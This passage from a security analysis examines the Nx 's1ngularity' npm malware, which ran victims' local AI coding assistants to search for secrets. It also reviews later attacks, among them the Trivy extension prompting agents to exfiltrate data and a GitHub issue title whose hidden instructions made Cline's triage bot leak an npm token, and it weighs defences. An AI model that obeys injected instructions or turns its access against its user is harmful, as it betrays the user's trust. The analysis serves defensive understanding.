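Before the Nx malware, LameHug had used AI during an attack, and the attacker who tampered with the Amazon Q extension had tried to turn a local assistant against its user. Kurmi mentions the Amazon Q case, so "first known case" is true only if failed attempts don't count. The narrower claim, that the Nx malware was the first to use a local assistant this way successfully, is true as far as public records go.

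The security company Recorded Future is sceptical of "first-ever" claims about AI malware. Its *AI Malware* counts four such announcements between July and November 2025, including those for LameHug and PromptLock, and argues that vendors often claim more than others can verify. On its five-level scale of how maturely attackers use AI, it puts the Nx malware at level three, alongside LameHug, and the Amazon Q extension at level two.

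Recorded Future bases the Nx rating on "successful use of LLMs", but it wrongly says that the package used AI to exploit GitHub Actions. The malware used AI only later, to search victims' machines.

### Would ordinary code have worked better?

Wiz argues that the attackers could have written the search code in advance, tested it and shipped it inside the package instead of relying on AI assistants. The assistants behaved differently from run to run, and some refused. Using them also meant contacting the AI companies' servers, which probably logged the requests. If the campaign had lasted longer, those companies could have blocked it.

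The wallet prompt supports Wiz's argument, because it listed folders and file names, so the model had little to work out. The later prompts relied more on the model's judgement, but in McCarty's test they often produced enormous lists of mostly ordinary files.

The point about logs is weaker because the assistants ran on the victims' own accounts, so an AI company's logs would lead investigators to the victims instead of the attackers. The logs could still have helped stop the attack, because many victims' assistants received exactly the same prompt.

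Wiz also offers two theories for why attackers might use AI this way. One is that it helps them avoid detection. Security software that looks for known malicious code may not recognise a request in plain English, and the commands the assistant runs in response can vary. Analysts who run a suspicious package on a test machine would also miss the AI search unless that machine had an assistant installed.

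In the Nx attack, this probably helped the attackers very little because the rest of the script was conspicuous. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged its ordinary steps, and a user noticed the malware within about two hours.

Wiz's other theory is that security software may trust an installed assistant more than an unknown program, and so let the assistant run a search that it would block from a new script. This is plausible, but Wiz gives no example of it happening. That trust would also have helped only with the search, not with copying the files.

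McCarty rates the technique's value to attackers more highly. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) summarises an interview in which McCarty describes it as a form of "living off the land", which means using trusted tools already on the victim's machine. McCarty considers the assistants unpredictable but reliable enough to be useful across many victims. A model can also adapt its search to the machine it is on.

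The victims paid for the AI through their own accounts, so the search cost the attackers almost nothing. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets, but even those were a gain for the attackers.

But McCarty and Wiz can both be right, because they make different comparisons. McCarty's argument shows that the AI search was better than no search, while Wiz compares it with a search by ordinary code. No one appears to have tested both kinds of search on the same machines, so it is unclear how much the attackers lost by using AI. I think the evidence favours Wiz on the wallet search, where the attackers already knew which file names they wanted.

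Wiz believes the attackers used AI "just for the novelty of it". The name "s1ngularity", which alludes to runaway AI progress, fits that explanation. However, the attackers seem to have reworded the prompt three times in about two hours, which suggests they also wanted the search to work.

### Google's name for the malware

In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group listed a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT among malware "observed in operations". Google does not mention Nx there, but its description matches the s1ngularity malware, including the public GitHub repository and the AI search on the victim's machine. Recorded Future treats QUIETVAULT and s1ngularity as the same malware.

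The same Google report covers PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so antivirus software would not recognise it. Google says it disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and trained Gemini to refuse such requests more reliably. The report gives no specific countermeasure for QUIETVAULT. Disabling accounts would have been less useful against the Nx malware, since the accounts it used belonged to the victims.

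### Later attacks that used AI agents

The closest successor was a compromised VS Code extension for Trivy, a security scanner, in early 2026. According to grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension*, the malicious versions tried to start the assistants Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro. grith sells protection for AI agents, but the official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, confirms that the attackers designed the extension to steal data through a local AI coding agent.

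The Trivy attackers asked the assistants to do more than the Nx attackers had. Their first prompt presented the theft as a forensic investigation and asked the assistants to send out what they found through any available channel. The second asked them to publish a report in the victim's GitHub account. grith found no evidence that either prompt succeeded, so the assistants apparently did not help the attackers.

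AI may have done much more in the Trivy break-in. The GitHub account behind it described itself as an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.5. The account took over Trivy's repository within 45 minutes, through a workflow with the same risky trigger as the one in Nx. A person may have guided the account, as grith acknowledges.

An attack on the AI coding assistant Cline in February 2026 followed a similar pattern. Someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program, adding a post-install script that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records no other changes to the package and describes OpenClaw as non-malicious. Users downloaded the release about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to the account quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines (grith.ai)* (2026).

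OpenClaw seems not to have helped the attacker. A reader on LWN pointed out that it needs access keys for a model before it can do anything, and the blog post *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* says it apparently came without instructions. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low, but StepSecurity considers OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install without the user's knowledge.

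Again, AI was more useful to the attacker before the malicious release. According to the account on LWN, the attacker hid instructions in the title of a GitHub issue, and an AI bot that sorted Cline's issues followed them. That led to the theft of the npm token.

SANDWORM_MODE, an npm worm from the same month, added a malicious tool server to the victim's AI assistants, such as Claude Code and Cursor, according to SC Media. The descriptions of the server's tools contained hidden instructions to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and npm settings. The worm relied on the assistant reading these instructions during use, whereas the Nx malware started an assistant with its own prompt. It is unclear how many secrets the worm obtained through the assistants. Endor Labs reports that all the known malicious packages are now off npm.

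Other malware has targeted AI coding assistants without using the AI at all:

- Tenable describes malware that adds a command to the settings of several assistants, so that the malware runs whenever the developer starts a session.
- Aoki, a credential stealer, takes the access keys and tokens that assistants use, as Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reports.
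- A compromised Claude Code extension for the Cursor editor, which Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, analyses, installed an ordinary SSH backdoor for remote access.

AI has probably helped attackers more when they ran it themselves. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which Chinese state hackers used Claude Code for much of the attack. Recorded Future gives that campaign its highest rating so far, level four, though critics dispute how autonomous it was, since people still made some of the decisions. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was reporting that attackers more broadly were moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI.

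### Which protections would have stopped the Nx malware?

| Measure | Step it would have stopped | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disable install scripts | npm running telemetry.js | No published test on the Nx malware, but follows from how it started |
| Delay new package versions | Installing a malicious release | No published test, but follows from the timeline |
| Restrict assistants' file access | The AI search | Partly tested on victims' machines |
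| Watch for assistants started by other programs | The AI search | Advised; the published test detected other steps |

Only the first two could have protected the tokens and environment variables, which telemetry.js collected without any help from AI.

On 27 August 2025, Snyk recommended disabling install scripts. pnpm, an alternative to npm, had blocked dependencies' scripts by default since January 2025, according to Stephane Robert's blog. But the malware could still have infected a pnpm user's machine through the Nx Console extension, because the extension's version check used npm's own tool, npx.

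npm made the same change in version 12, on 8 July 2026. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, explains that npm now skips scripts the user hasn't approved, prints a warning and finishes the installation. Some legitimate packages need approval because they compile code or download files when they install. This leaves a gap: if a user has already approved a package's scripts, a compromised version may still be able to run one. npm's approval tool shows the command that a script runs, but not what the script does.

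Attackers have also found other ways to run code. According to Backslash Security, a 2026 wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm used the settings files of code editors and AI agents to run when a developer opened a project or started an AI session.

Waiting a day before installing new versions would have kept out every malicious release, since npm had removed the last of them within twelve hours. pnpm has applied a 24-hour delay by default since version 11, released in April 2026.

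Kurmi's article announced a similar check that blocks pull requests adding very new packages. The default is two days, on the grounds that researchers catch most such attacks within 24 hours. The check would not have stopped a developer from installing nx directly, or the Nx Console extension from fetching the latest version.

Snyk advises limiting which files and network services an assistant can reach. The attack provides some evidence that this works, because Gemini CLI's workspace limit stopped some runs. The protection is far from complete, though, since a search inside the permitted folder can still find any secrets kept there.

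Wiz recommends checking that a person or a trusted program is controlling any AI assistant that runs. Splunk's *Analytics Story* offers material for detecting QUIETVAULT. StepSecurity tested its monitoring on a real malicious release, but the warnings Kurmi describes concern the GitHub tool and network connections, not an assistant starting.

Kurmi and Snyk also tell users to search their command history for the permissive flags. But an infected machine could have a clean history, because shells normally record the commands a user types, and telemetry.js started the assistants directly.
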